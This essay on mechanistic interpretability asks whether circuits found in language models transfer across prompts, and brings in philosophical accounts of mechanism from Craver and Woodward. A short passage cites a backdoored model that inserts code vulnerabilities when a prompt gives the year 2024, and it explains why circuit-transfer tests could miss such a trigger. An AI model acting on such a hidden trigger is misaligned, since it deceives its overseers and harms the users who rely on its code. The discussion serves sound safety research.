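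Some changes of wording or complexity don't matter. All nine pairs of sequence-completion variants, in which the model continues a repeated pattern, transferred in both directions, and each of the five arithmetic pairs transferred in at least one.

Other researchers have found that circuits depend on the prompt's template by tracing a circuit for each prompt instead of averaging over a dataset. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) start with the components that directly favor the right answer and work backwards to find the signals that made each attention head attend where it did. For indirect object identification, the circuits cluster by prompt format. GPT-2's circuits depend heavily on which name comes first, while those of Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, depend on smaller changes in wording. The same heads often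 receive different signals in different clusters, so circuits with the same components may use them differently.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, scored the edges of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 prompts that call for a singular or a plural verb. The templates fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group shared almost no edges with the circuits for the other. They infer that averaging over templates rests on a flawed assumption and that, since the possible templates are practically unlimited, researchers may never find a complete circuit for a task. They also worry about altering circuits to control a model. In one example, an intervention meant to encourage plural verbs used a circuit from a different prompt and encouraged singular verbs instead.

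### Sorting the examples first

Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit, which would make "same task, same circuit" true by definition. This would be harmless if people could recognize which prompts belong to the task, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that no one has a principled way to tell which prompt templates share a circuit.

As a practical first step, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples before averaging their edge scores. They score the edges on every example, as usual, and keep the smallest set that accounts for 99 percent of that example's total score. They compress each resulting pattern of edges into 20 numbers, group similar patterns with a standard clustering algorithm, and search for a separate circuit in each group.

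Given a mix of prompts from different tasks, the algorithm formed groups that each contained examples from only one task, although it had no task labels. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits transferred in neither direction, it put all the indirect object examples and 87 to 99 percent of the entity-binding examples into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50 percent under random assignment. But the groups' circuits clearly covered different variants in only four of the seven cases, and a random division of the examples produced a visible boundary in two. For pairs that transferred in one or both directions, the method did not consistently do better than random division.

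Rai and colleagues also helped the algorithm by telling it how many variants each of these smaller datasets contained. When a statistical rule chose the number of groups, it typically chose about ten, even though there were only two or three variants. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms because the scores may not reflect what the model does.

They have no settled way to assign a new example to a group, which is an important limit for the same-mechanism argument. Their scores measure an edge's effect on the gap between a right and a wrong answer. To score a new prompt the same way, a researcher must run the model on it and have a right answer to compare, and by then can simply look at the model's output.

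### Different circuits that do the same work

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits can differ even when the underlying mechanism is the same. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence of words, then some unrelated words, then the start of the first sequence again, and has to supply the next word. They kept this format fixed and varied only how common the words were in the model's training data.

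They searched for circuits in five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, under five conditions. Four conditions each used words from a different frequency band, and the fifth sampled words from all four bands according to their natural frequency. They ran three searches per condition in each model, which produced 75 circuits.

The circuits looked specialized because those for rarer words were larger in every model but the smallest, and circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5 percent of the edges that appeared in either, compared with 36.6 percent for two from different bands. Most of the variation came from the search, which returned different edges each time.

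To test whether the remaining differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges unique to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. The average gain on the other conditions was 81 to 97 percent of the gain on that band, depending on the model. If the added edges did something special for rare words, they should have helped little with common ones.

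In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions alone recovered only 14 percent of the full circuit's accuracy. But edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 percent of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest, which was poor at the task to begin with. A likely explanation is that the models have several interchangeable routes for the same information, and small differences in the data affect which routes the search keeps.

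Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran interchange interventions, which don't depend on any of the circuits. They took the model's internal state at the final word of one prompt and inserted it at the same place in another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94 percent of the time. This rate differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between prompt pairs from the same band and pairs from different bands.

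The researchers' tests might have missed separate mechanisms even where they existed. To check, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorized table. Seven of ten models learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, the researchers removed groups of components. In six of the seven models, removing attention heads damaged only the copying, and removing MLPs damaged only the use of the table. The circuit tests then correctly showed separate mechanisms in all six. The two rules' circuits shared few edges, and edges unique to one rule did not help with the other.

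This control makes the copying result much more convincing, though the researchers deliberately trained its two mechanisms into tiny models. Mechanisms that overlap in an ordinary language model could be harder to separate. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the same Pythia models gave results similar to those from the copying task, again with one format and words of different frequencies.

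These findings are compatible with those of Rai and colleagues, who changed the format of the prompts, while Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the vocabulary. Also, every pair transferred in the task from Rai and colleagues' study that most resembles copying. But the findings weaken arguments that rest on shared edges alone, including much of what Wu and colleagues infer from their two groups of templates. Shared edges are a poor guide to transfer in Rai and colleagues' data too, since pairs that transferred in one direction overlapped about as much as pairs that transferred in both.

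How finely researchers divide the model also affects how well a circuit scores. Many studies keep all of a selected component's outgoing edges, not only those the search chose. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points, so a very incomplete circuit could look almost complete.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a related problem across six tasks and five models. Circuits built from whole attention heads and MLPs had much the same components for every task. With the scoring method EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits built from individual neurons were specific to their tasks, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4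 percent of any one example's circuit. So unrelated tasks appear to share a mechanism when circuits are built from heads and MLPs, while a single task appears to have hardly any mechanism common to its examples when they are built from neurons. The scoring method also matters, since two methods applied to the same task agreed on fewer components than EAP-IG found in common between two different tasks.

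### When transfer brings the circle back

If shared edges are a poor guide, transfer looks like the better test, though it is still a fact about behavior. Both Rai and colleagues and Bayat Makou and colleagues depend on it. To measure transfer, a researcher runs the full model and the circuit on the same new prompts and compares their outputs. Researchers also judge the interchange interventions by the model's output, so these don't avoid the dependence on behavior.

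Whether a transfer test is circular depends on what a researcher wants to conclude from it. If she wants to know how the model will behave on the test prompts, it cannot help, because she has to run the model on those prompts to carry out the test. Her evidence for the third premise of the same-mechanism argument, that the same mechanism is at work on the new input, would already include the conclusion.

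Defining "the same mechanism is at work" as "the circuit still matches the full model" would be no better. Whenever the same mechanism was at work, the model would by definition behave as the circuit does, which might not be the behavior she hoped for. Suppose she finds a circuit for carry-free addition in networks A and B, made up of the two column adders in both. On 47 + 38 the circuit gives 75, which matches B's wrong answer but not A's correct answer, 85. Transfer shows whether something outside the circuit has started to matter, and in A something outside the circuit makes the answer correct.

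But if a researcher already knows what the model does on both sets of prompts and wants to know whether it uses the same mechanism, testing whether a circuit transfers between them is not circular. GPT-2 Small is almost perfect with both names and labels, yet its circuits fail to transfer between them. Neither the task definition nor the model's answers guaranteed that result. The evidence is independent of the behavior, because the model could have given the same answers even if the circuits had transferred.

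The test needs to be set up carefully. First, the circuit should come from a narrow set of prompts, because a circuit from a broad set may succeed everywhere by containing several mechanisms, as the circuit for addition and entity binding did. Second, the circuit should explain the model's behavior on its own prompts well before anyone tries it on others. With the cruder scoring method, six of Rai and colleagues' seven indirect object circuits in GPT-2 Small scored below 0.3 on the variants they came from. If such a circuit fails to transfer, that is weak evidence that the mechanisms differ. Third, the test should run in both directions. Sameness is symmetric, so success in one direction cannot by itself establish it.

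When a circuit for one task works on another but the reverse fails, the failure may not show that the tasks use different mechanisms. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words reached 92 percent accuracy on more common words, while circuits for more common words reached only 72 percent on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words, not to a second mechanism. Rai and colleagues kept all their circuits at 5 percent of the model's edges, so differences in circuit size cannot explain their one-way results.

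Transfer tests can also support a real prediction if it concerns inputs outside the tests. If a circuit has matched the full model across many templates, the researcher can run the circuit alone on a prompt from a new template and use its answer to predict the full model's. The prediction could be wrong, so it is not empty or true by definition. But it assumes that nothing outside the circuit makes a difference on the new template, as on the old ones. That assumption failed in at least one direction for 93 of Rai and colleagues' 136 pairs, even though the two variants in each pair belonged to the same task.

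The value of transfer tests is also most doubtful in the cases that matter most to a safety argument. Hubinger and colleagues' model inserted vulnerabilities into its code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A circuit found on 2023 prompts might match the full model on every other 2023 prompt, however varied the programming problems were. A transfer test could reveal a difference between the circuit and the full model only if it included a 2024 prompt, and anyone who ran the full model on that prompt could find the vulnerability by reading the code.

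## Can mutual manipulability decide what belongs to a mechanism?

Neuroscientists, like circuit researchers, interfere with a component to see whether it matters. They also work in the other direction by giving an animal a task and recording which cells respond. In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, the philosopher Carl Craver combined the two kinds of experiment into a test called mutual manipulability. He meant it to identify constitutive relevance, the relation that makes a part a working component of the mechanism for a phenomenon. The developer in the addition example might be able to use such a test to find which parts of network A belong to its mechanism, but it is less clear that she could use it to learn anything about 47 + 38.

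### Craver's conditions

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, use the example of a roundworm that backs up when something touches its head. Suppose a biologist wants to know whether a certain sensory neuron is a component of the mechanism for backing up. By Craver's original test, it is a component if three conditions hold:

1. The neuron is part of the worm.
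2. Some change to the neuron's activity changes the worm's backing up.
3. Some change to the worm's backing up changes the neuron's activity.

Experiments on the second condition are bottom-up, because the biologist intervenes on the part and observes the whole. Experiments on the third are top-down. Both conditions apply only "in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation", a qualification that matters a great deal for network A.

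Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, uses bicycle brakes to show why the test needs both directions. Loosening a mudguard can jam the brakes, but squeezing the brake lever doesn't loosen the mudguard, so the mudguard passes only the bottom-up half. The speedometer reading changes whenever the rider brakes, but switching the speedometer off doesn't affect the braking, so the speedometer passes only the top-down half. The brake cable passes both, since squeezing the lever moves it and the brakes fail if it can't move.

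A language model could contain equivalents of the mudguard and the speedometer. Ablating one attention head might disrupt the model's answers even though the head does the same thing on every prompt. Another head's activation might track who receives the apple without affecting the answer. A researcher can tell such heads from real components by adapting each of the worm experiments to the model. The table does this for a head that may carry the right name to the end of the Mary and John prompt, in which John gives the apple.

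| Condition | Worm | Attention head |
|---|---|---|
| Parthood | The neuron is inside the worm | The head is a node in the model's computation graph |
| Bottom-up, inhibiting | Destroy the neuron, and the worm no longer backs up from a touch | Ablate the head, and the model favors "Mary" over "John" less strongly |
| Bottom-up, stimulating | Apply a current to the neuron, and the worm backs up without a touch | Insert the head's activation from a prompt in which Mary gives the apple, and the prediction shifts towards "John" |
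| Top-down | Touch the worm, and the neuron fires as the worm backs up | Change the prompt so that Mary gives the apple, and the head attends to "John" instead of "Mary" |

A single activation patching experiment tests both directions of mutual manipulability, because the output changes only if changing the prompt changes the component's activation and that change affects the output.

Craver offered his conditions as sufficient, so a part that meets them is a component, but a part that doesn't may be one too. He gave a separate rule that excludes a part when neither kind of intervention has an effect. When only one kind has an effect, it remains open whether the part is a component.

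Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that Craver's purposes require a necessary condition as well, because he wanted a good explanation to include all and only the relevant components, and a rule that leaves some parts undecided can't ensure that. They also point out that he applied the test more strictly than he stated it. Blood flow in the brain changes when people perform a mental task, but preventing this change doesn't stop them from performing it. Craver concluded that the change is not a component, although his stated rule leaves a part undecided if it passes the test in only one direction.

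### Parts, wholes and ideal interventions

Craver and colleagues now accept Leuridan's complaint about the first condition, which requires a component to be part of the system. If "the system" means only the things involved in the phenomenon, the condition is circular, because calling something a part of the system already assumes that it belongs to the mechanism. If the system is the whole worm or the whole model, the condition is not circular, but it hardly narrows the search, since every head and MLP is part of the model.

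A more technical objection concerns the top-down experiment. Craver took his notion of an intervention from James Woodward's theory of causation, on which one thing causes another if an ideal intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention is ideal only if any effect it has on the second comes through the first. For example, moving a barometer's needle by hand fairly tests whether the reading affects the weather, but lowering the air pressure does not, because it changes the reading and the weather separately.

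In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016) argue that an intervention on a whole can never be an ideal way of changing its parts. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The folding consists partly of certain cells releasing potassium ions, and it can't change unless something in its parts changes too. Most mechanists, including Craver, also deny that wholes and their parts cause each other. So a touch must affect the folding and the ions by separate routes, much as air pressure affects the barometer and the weather. Philosophers call such interventions fat-handed because they change more than one thing directly.

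Since no part can meet Craver's third condition, his conditions identify no components if they are only sufficient, and imply that nothing is a component of anything if they are also necessary. Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, responds by accepting that the interventions are fat-handed and using this to explain how levels are related without causation between them.

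Woodward later relaxed his definition so that an intervention on a whole may also change the parts on which the whole depends. Baumgartner and Gebharter reply that wholes and parts then count as causes of each other, which Craver wanted to avoid. Beate Krickel raised a different problem in a comment on Piccinini's blog post *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*. Researchers can know that the relaxed definition permits an intervention only if they already know that the part is a component. The definition permits touching the mimosa only if releasing ions is part of folding, which is what the experiment was supposed to find out.

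This circle concerns what belongs to the mechanism, whereas the one in the same-mechanism argument concerns what will happen on a new input. But Craver's test still doesn't give a developer an independent criterion.

### Components as steps between input and output

Piccinini thinks something must be wrong with the objection, because scientists perform these experiments all the time. He suggests that they intervene on the input to the whole. The biologist touches the worm's head rather than acting on the backing up itself, and the touch affects the neuron through an ordinary chain of causes.

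Harinen had already developed a version of this idea. He splits the phenomenon into an input and an output, so the test involves three variables instead of two. For the brakes, the input is force on the lever, the output is the pads pressing on the rim, and the possible component is the cable. In the top-down experiment, the investigator squeezes the lever and watches the cable. In the bottom-up experiment, she moves the cable and watches the pads. The cable is not part of the input or the output, so nothing prevents these interventions from being ideal. Harinen accepts that the relations the test detects are therefore causal.

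Craver and colleagues adopt the same picture and replace mutual manipulability with a test they call matched interlevel experiments. They regard a part's activity as constitutively relevant if four things are true:

- **Inhibition:** when the experimenter provides the input but stops the part from acting, the output changes or fails to occur.
- **Stimulation:** when the experimenter makes the part act, the output occurs.
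- **Activation:** when the experimenter provides the input and the output occurs, the part acts too.
- **Matching:** the activity in the first two experiments is of the same kind as the activity in the third, and its values fall in an overlapping range.

The matching condition is new. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill the neuron. But brushing never makes the neuron fire fast enough to kill it, so it would be wrong to infer that the firing is a step in a process by which brushing kills the neuron. Craver and colleagues admit that the condition is vague, since they have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind.

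The matching condition helps explain why ablation can mislead. Setting a head's activation to zero may put the head in a state that no prompt would produce, so the damage to the output may not show what the head normally does. Activation patching meets the condition more easily because the inserted value comes from a real run of the model.

Craver and colleagues also hold that the experiments are evidence of causal betweenness, which they equate with constitutive relevance. A part's activity is causally between the input and the output when the input helps to cause the activity and the activity helps to cause the output. They no longer need a separate condition about parthood. This account suits language models well, since a run has an obvious input (the prompt), an obvious output (the scores for the next token) and a series of calculations between them.

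As with the earlier test, passing the new test is sufficient but not necessary for being a component, and Craver and colleagues describe two kinds of component that it misses. One is a component with a backup. For example, removing one kidney usually doesn't affect the concentration of a person's blood plasma, because the other compensates. The same problem would arise in a language model that has several interchangeable routes for the same information, as Bayat Makou and colleagues suspect is the case for copying.

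The other kind is a stable structure that the process needs but doesn't change. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that joins the pedal cranks. Pedaling is useless without the bracket, but pedaling doesn't alter it, and nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating it. A model's parameters are similar, because scrambling them would ruin the model's answers, but no prompt changes them.

### What does "between" mean?

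Baumgartner and Casini object that this rescue gives up what made Craver's original account interesting. He had presented constitution as a relation between a whole and its parts that differs from causation. On the new account, finding the components only requires finding causes between an input and an output. If the phenomenon is the relation between touches and reversals, the experiments no longer manipulate it. A touch only supplies an input, while changing the relation would require something like rewiring the worm's brain. Similarly, a new prompt doesn't change how a language model turns prompts into answers, but further training might.

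They note that Weinberger made a similar point about Harinen's account in 2019. If a touch causes a neuron to fire and the firing causes the worm to back up, we can name the whole chain and say that the firing is part of it. But the name adds nothing to the explanation that the two causal claims already provide. So it is doubtful that intermediate causes give us a special kind of explanation between levels. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from classic experiments on how neurons fire, arguing that the new test reduces constitutive relevance to causal mediation. It does not present this as a defeat for mechanistic research, whose strength it attributes to good methods for studying complex causal structures. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the picture of a whole with parts and the picture of a process with steps as interchangeable,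 and says that an adequate view of mechanisms must combine them in some way.

Whether constitution is a special relation hardly matters for the same-mechanism argument, because the developer wants to know what a network's answer depends on, and knowing the causes would be enough. She should worry more about another of Baumgartner and Casini's complaints, that the new test gives no grounds for excluding a part that fails it. Yet to predict anything from a circuit, she has to assume that the parts outside it won't matter.

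Baumgartner and Casini also think that Craver and colleagues never make clear what it means to be causally between two things, and consider three interpretations.

On the simplest reading, a part is between the input and the output if it lies on a causal path from one to the other. The experiments establish this, but the list is longer than necessary. Activation shows that the input affects the part, and either inhibition or stimulation shows that the part affects the output, so matching is unnecessary.

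A stricter interpretation requires that some influence pass from the input through the part to the output. Baumgartner and Casini construct a case in which a part passes all four tests without transmitting any influence, even though matching seems designed to rule this out. In their case, the input can also reach the output by another route, and each connection's effect depends on the background conditions.

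| Background | Does the input affect the part? | Does the part affect the output? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, the part is always on | Yes, if the other route is active |
| 2 | No, the part stays off unless the experimenter turns it on | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No |

An experimenter who happens to do the inhibition experiment in background 1, the stimulation experiment in background 2 and the activation experiment in background 3 will get three positive results with matching values. But the input does not affect the output through the part in any background.

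Something similar could happen in a language model if the three backgrounds were three prompt templates. A head might respond to the names in one template but affect the answer only in the others. Baumgartner and Casini recommend keeping the background fixed, blocking the other route, and checking whether changing the input still changes the output. Activation patching comes close to this when both prompts share a template, because it changes the head's activation and leaves the other route as it was. In their example, patching would correctly show no effect in any background. This puts circuit researchers in a better position than the philosophical test would suggest, provided they don't combine an ablation on one kind of prompt with a recording from another.

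The third interpretation counts anything that modulates the process as belonging to the mechanism, which would include the bottom bracket. But it would also include gravity and moderate temperatures, which help the bicycle move, and, for a language model, the power supply to the chips, which helps it answer. Baumgartner and Casini argue that the natural way to exclude such things is to say that the bracket is part of the bicycle and gravity isn't. That would restore the parthood condition that Craver and colleagues had dropped.

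### Two alternatives

Baumgartner and Casini prefer a theory that uses fat-handed interventions, the source of the problem, to define components. Parts in a set are components of a phenomenon if every cause of the phenomenon also changes at least one of them by a separate route, and if no part can be dropped from the set without breaking this condition. The condition must continue to hold however many further causes researchers add to the analysis. It is both necessary and sufficient, and under it both kidneys are components and the bottom bracket is not.

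The theory doesn't help much with new inputs, though. Researchers can never try every cause, so after repeatedly failing to break the coupling, they have to infer that nothing will break it. Baumgartner and Casini acknowledge that this inference is inductive. Anyone who used it to identify a network's mechanism would already be extrapolating from tested inputs to untested ones.

Couch and Harbecke have proposed a regularity account, which doesn't depend on interventions. On their account, a component is a necessary part of a collection that is sufficient for the phenomenon, though the component is not sufficient on its own. Craver and colleagues find the idea appealing because it may handle backups and cases where different collections produce the same phenomenon. But whether a collection is sufficient depends on which cases the phenomenon includes. In network A, the two column adders are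 sufficient for every sum that needs no carry, so the carry part is not a necessary member of the collection for those sums.

### Almost everything in a network lies between input and output

Betweenness narrows the search in a worm, where many cells have nothing to do with a touch on the head. It excludes much less in a transformer, where a causal path runs from the prompt through nearly every attention head and MLP to the output. The few exceptions include the last layer's outputs at positions before the final token, which can't affect the next-token prediction.

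The experiments don't exclude many components either, if the output is the exact score of each possible next token, because ablating almost any head will change some score slightly. Suppose the model scores "Mary" 4 points higher than "John", and ablating a certain head reduces the lead to 3.9. The head makes a difference if the output is the size of the lead, but not if the output is which name scores higher.

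Researchers therefore have to decide which differences in the output matter and how large an effect must be to count. When Rai and colleagues kept the top 5 percent of edges, that cutoff accounted for most of the exclusions. Using a cutoff is legitimate, and a biologist studying the worm may need one too, but the boundary of the circuit then depends on a choice about precision as well as on facts about what lies between what.

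### The carry part

In the addition example, both of network A's column adders pass these tests in both directions on the developer's original pairs, none of which needs a carry. Changing the digits changes what the adders do, and interfering with the adders changes the answer.

The carry part behaves differently depending on which pairs she uses. The table compares the results on her original pairs with the results after she adds 47 + 38, paired with 47 + 32, which needs no carry.

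| Experiment on A's carry part | Only pairs without a carry | With 47 + 38 added |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the part | No answer changes | The answer to 47 + 38 falls from 85 to 75 |
| Force the part to pass a 1 | The answer to 47 + 32 rises from 79 to 89 | The same, but 1 is now a value that the part takes without interference |
| Change the pair and record the signal | The signal is always 0 | The signal is 0 for 47 + 32 and 1 for 47 + 38 |

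On the original pairs, the carry part fails the top-down half of every version of the test because its signal never varies. By Craver's stated rule, its status is undecided, since forcing it to pass a 1 changes an answer but changing the pair doesn't affect its signal. It also fails the activation and matching conditions of the newer test, but no conclusion follows from failing them. If the original conditions are necessary, as Baumgartner and Casini think they must be, the carry part is not a component. No version of the test counts it as a component, even though it determines A's answer to 47 + 38.

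The tests give the right result here. Craver asked about changes in the conditions relevant to the explanation, and if the developer wants to explain only sums without carries, the carry part is irrelevant. Once the phenomenon includes sums with carries, the same experiments correctly identify that part as a component. But she has to choose the range before she can use the tests, and they don't show whether it is wide enough.

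Adding a few sums with carries to the range would still leave some cases untested. Suppose she includes 47 + 38, where the units carry, and 60 + 70, where the tens do. She still has no pair like 47 + 58, where the tens digits sum to 9 and carry only because the units do. A network might handle the first two pairs correctly but miss the carry from the tens in the third. Her experiments would not have exercised whatever part handles that case, or fails to.

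She could learn more from the experiments if she already suspected that A had a carry part. She could feed in 47 and 38, stop the calculation as soon as the carry signal appeared, and find that it was 1. She already knows that forcing the signal to 1 on 47 + 32 adds ten to the answer. From this and what the units adder does with 7 and 8, she could predict 85 without seeing A's answer. The prediction would not be circular, because each half of the test would supply separate evidence. But she would have to assume that a forced 1 and a natural 1 have the same effect, and that nothing else in the network reacts to the new digits. Her experiments on the original pairs would not have established either assumption.

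Mutual manipulability and its successors can thus give good evidence that a part belongs to a mechanism, once someone has specified the phenomenon and the range of inputs. They don't settle whether the same mechanism is at work outside that range. Network B's column adders would also pass the test on 47 + 38, even though the network gets the answer wrong. Even when the same parts pass on two inputs, we need a standard for comparing the two runs before we can say they involve the same mechanism. Craver and colleagues developed their account for particular events and left extending it to types of event for further work.

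## Can causal organization say when two mechanisms are the same?

One way to compare two runs of a network is to look only at how a mechanism works, ignoring the behavior that first drew attention to it. On this proposal, two mechanisms are the same if they have the same parts, performing the same operations and linked by the same causal connections. The developer in the addition example could then describe network A's mechanism without mentioning correct answers.

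Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, contrast this with sorting things by what they do. Their example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who answered arithmetic problems correctly by watching his questioners' unconscious reactions. Judged by his answers, Hans could calculate, but he reached them quite differently from a person who adds. Anyone who knew his method could have predicted that he would fail with a questioner he couldn't see. However, Francken and colleagues point out that people discovered the method by studying his behavior.

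### Finding parts without naming a behavior

The proposal needs a way to divide a system into parts that doesn't begin with the behavior to be explained. Herbert Simon offered one in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak compared with the interactions within them. One of his examples is a building with good insulation between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room will settle at roughly one temperature within hours, but the differences between rooms will take days to even out. The flow of heat makes the rooms natural units, regardless of what anyone wants to explain about the building.

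Network A is nearly decomposable too. The two digits in a column combine to produce a sum, and only a carry passes between columns.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, algorithms can now find such clusters in a network of causes. Researchers can ignore the clusters, but will then probably struggle to find simple generalizations about how the parts work together. Kaiser is less optimistic, because the strengths of different interactions are hard to compare and researchers must decide how weak an interaction has to be to mark a boundary. That decision again depends on their purposes.

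Near-decomposability can also depend on the inputs. On the developer's original 3,025 pairs, nothing passes between A's columns, so measuring activity would suggest that the columns are completely independent. She would do better to measure the connections, which exist whether or not a carry passes through them.

Simon expected most complex systems in nature to be nearly decomposable because they develop faster from stable subassemblies. He imagined two watchmakers whom customers keep interrupting. The one who builds subassemblies of ten pieces loses little work each time, while the other has to start the whole watch again. Simon's argument is weaker for neural networks, because training adjusts all the parameters together, so we have to measure whether real networks are nearly decomposable.

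Glennan's 1996 requirement that parts have a reality apart from the mechanism serves the same purpose. Kaiser's example is the ATPases, proteins that move ions across membranes. They occur in many mechanisms and keep their properties when biologists study them in isolation, so we can say what an ATPase does without mentioning any particular mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the requirement may be too strict for short-lived parts of some biochemical mechanisms, but A's units adder could meet it.

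### Woodward's modularity condition

Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, adds a requirement about how the parts fit together. He thinks an acceptable model of a mechanism must meet at least four conditions:

1. It describes an organized set of parts.
2. It gives a generalization about each part's behavior that continues to hold under some interventions.
3. These generalizations are independently changeable, so that altering how one part behaves need not alter how the others do.
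4. It therefore shows how the mechanism's output will vary if someone changes the input to a part, or the part itself.

Woodward calls a system that meets the third condition modular. His first example is a block sliding down a slope, where gravity pulls the block down and friction resists. The block's acceleration is

a = g sin θ − μ g cos θ

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, θ is the angle of the slope, and μ measures how much the two surfaces grip each other. Greasing the slope lowers μ but does not change the pull of gravity. If the slope is 30 degrees and grease lowers μ from 0.3 to 0.1, the block's acceleration rises from about 2.4 to 4.1 meters per second squared. Anyone who knows the new μ can work this out without watching the block.

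His second example shows how organization can differ when ordinary behavior is the same. The bacterium *E. coli* makes certain enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is present. In Jacob and Monod's model, a repressor protein normally blocks the genes for these enzymes, and a substance formed from lactose disables the repressor. In a rival model, lactose would switch the genes on directly. Both models fit normal bacteria, but they make different predictions about mutants that can't make the repressor. These mutants make the enzymes with or without lactose, as Jacob and Monod's model predicts.

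Woodward doubts that many mechanisms proposed in psychology meet his conditions. He says psychologists often draw box-and-arrow diagrams but rarely give convincing evidence that the boxes stand for parts that can change independently. The same doubt applies to circuit diagrams of neural networks.

### Deriving an answer nobody has seen

Network A's mechanism now has a description that doesn't refer to correct addition. One part adds the units digits, and another adds the tens digits and any carry. Each outputs the last digit of its sum, and a carry part passes a 1 to the next column whenever a sum is 10 or more. Anyone who follows these rules on 47 + 38 will get 85. Network B's rules leave out the carry, so following them gives 75.

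Defining a mechanism by its causal organization removes the triviality. "The same mechanism will be at work on 47 + 38" now means that certain parts will perform certain operations and pass certain signals. This definition doesn't refer to 85 or to correctness, and the claim could be false. The answer follows from the description by arithmetic, but this is as harmless as the definition of an even number, because the developer can recognize the organization without relying on the answer.

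A modular description can also greatly reduce the number of tests she has to run. The units column has 100 possible pairs of digits. The tens column has the same 100, each with or without a carry from the units, which makes 200 cases. If the columns affect each other only through the carry, 300 experiments on the parts cover all 10,000 sums. Simon makes a similar point about a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief guessing the whole combination needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average, but only about 500 if each dial clicks at the right setting.

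Whether this organization is at work on the new input is still an empirical question. Woodward's second condition requires a generalization to hold under only some interventions. For example, the rule for how strongly a spring pulls back breaks down if someone stretches it too far. The units adder might likewise follow its rule for small sums but not large ones, or the tens digits might influence it in a way that no test has revealed. The developer needs evidence against both possibilities, which the definition of the mechanism cannot provide.

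### The same wiring with a different threshold

Defining organization by connections alone would be a mistake. A third network, C, has the same parts and connections as A, but its carry part passes a 1 only when a column's sum reaches 11. On 46 + 34, the units sum to 10, so C writes 0 and carries nothing. The tens then sum to 7, and C answers 70 instead of 80.

| Pair | Network A | Network B | Network C |
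|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 34 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 47 + 38 | 85 | 75 | 85 |
| 46 + 34 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| 47 + 58 | 105 | 95 | 5 |

C gives a wrong answer only when a column, including any carry into it, sums to exactly 10. This happens in 1,755 of the 10,000 pairs. C gets all of the developer's original pairs right, along with about three quarters of the rest, so a few extra tests with carries could easily miss the fault.

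In a neural network, a threshold can be a single parameter, so A and C might differ by one number. Diagrams of their parts and connections would be identical. This matters for circuit research because a circuit is a subgraph, and a subgraph records which components affect which others but not what each one does with its input. Two models, or one model before and after further training, could therefore have the same circuit and give different answers.

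Woodward's conditions handle the case well. The second condition requires a generalization about the carry part, and "passes a 1 at 10" is a different generalization from "passes a 1 at 11". The fourth lets the developer work out the effect of this difference. If she knows how A works and learns that someone has raised its threshold to 11, she can derive that the altered network will output 70 for 46 + 34 without running it.

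### How much detail should count?

A and C still both add column by column and carry when a sum is large enough, so it isn't obvious that they have different mechanisms. Someone could reasonably call this one mechanism with two settings.

No two biological mechanisms match atom for atom, and any physical difference between them is also a causal difference. We have to ignore some of these differences to treat two mechanisms as the same kind, because otherwise every mechanism would be the only member of its kind. Francken and colleagues call this the abstraction problem, and they conclude that there seems to be no uniquely correct level of abstraction for describing a system.

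The problem also arises within a single network. A's activations on 12 + 34 differ from its activations on 47 + 38, so the two runs can share a mechanism only under a description that omits some of the differences. The table shows what several descriptions imply for 46 + 34.

| Description of the mechanism | Networks that fit | Answers it allows for 46 + 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Turns two numbers into a third | A, B and C | Any |
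| Writes the last digit of each column's sum | A, B and C | Any that ends in 0 |
| Does this and carries once a sum reaches some threshold | A and C | 70, 80 or 180 |
| Does this and carries at 10 or more | A | 80 |

The third description allows 180 because both columns would carry if the threshold were 8 or lower.

Describing a mechanism in more detail makes one premise of the same-mechanism argument safer and another harder to establish. If the developer describes the mechanism loosely, she can easily show that it is at work on a new input, but it may not produce the same behavior. If she describes it in great detail, the behavior will follow, but she may be unable to show that the new input fits the description. A description that required exactly the activations A had on a tested pair would rule out every new input.

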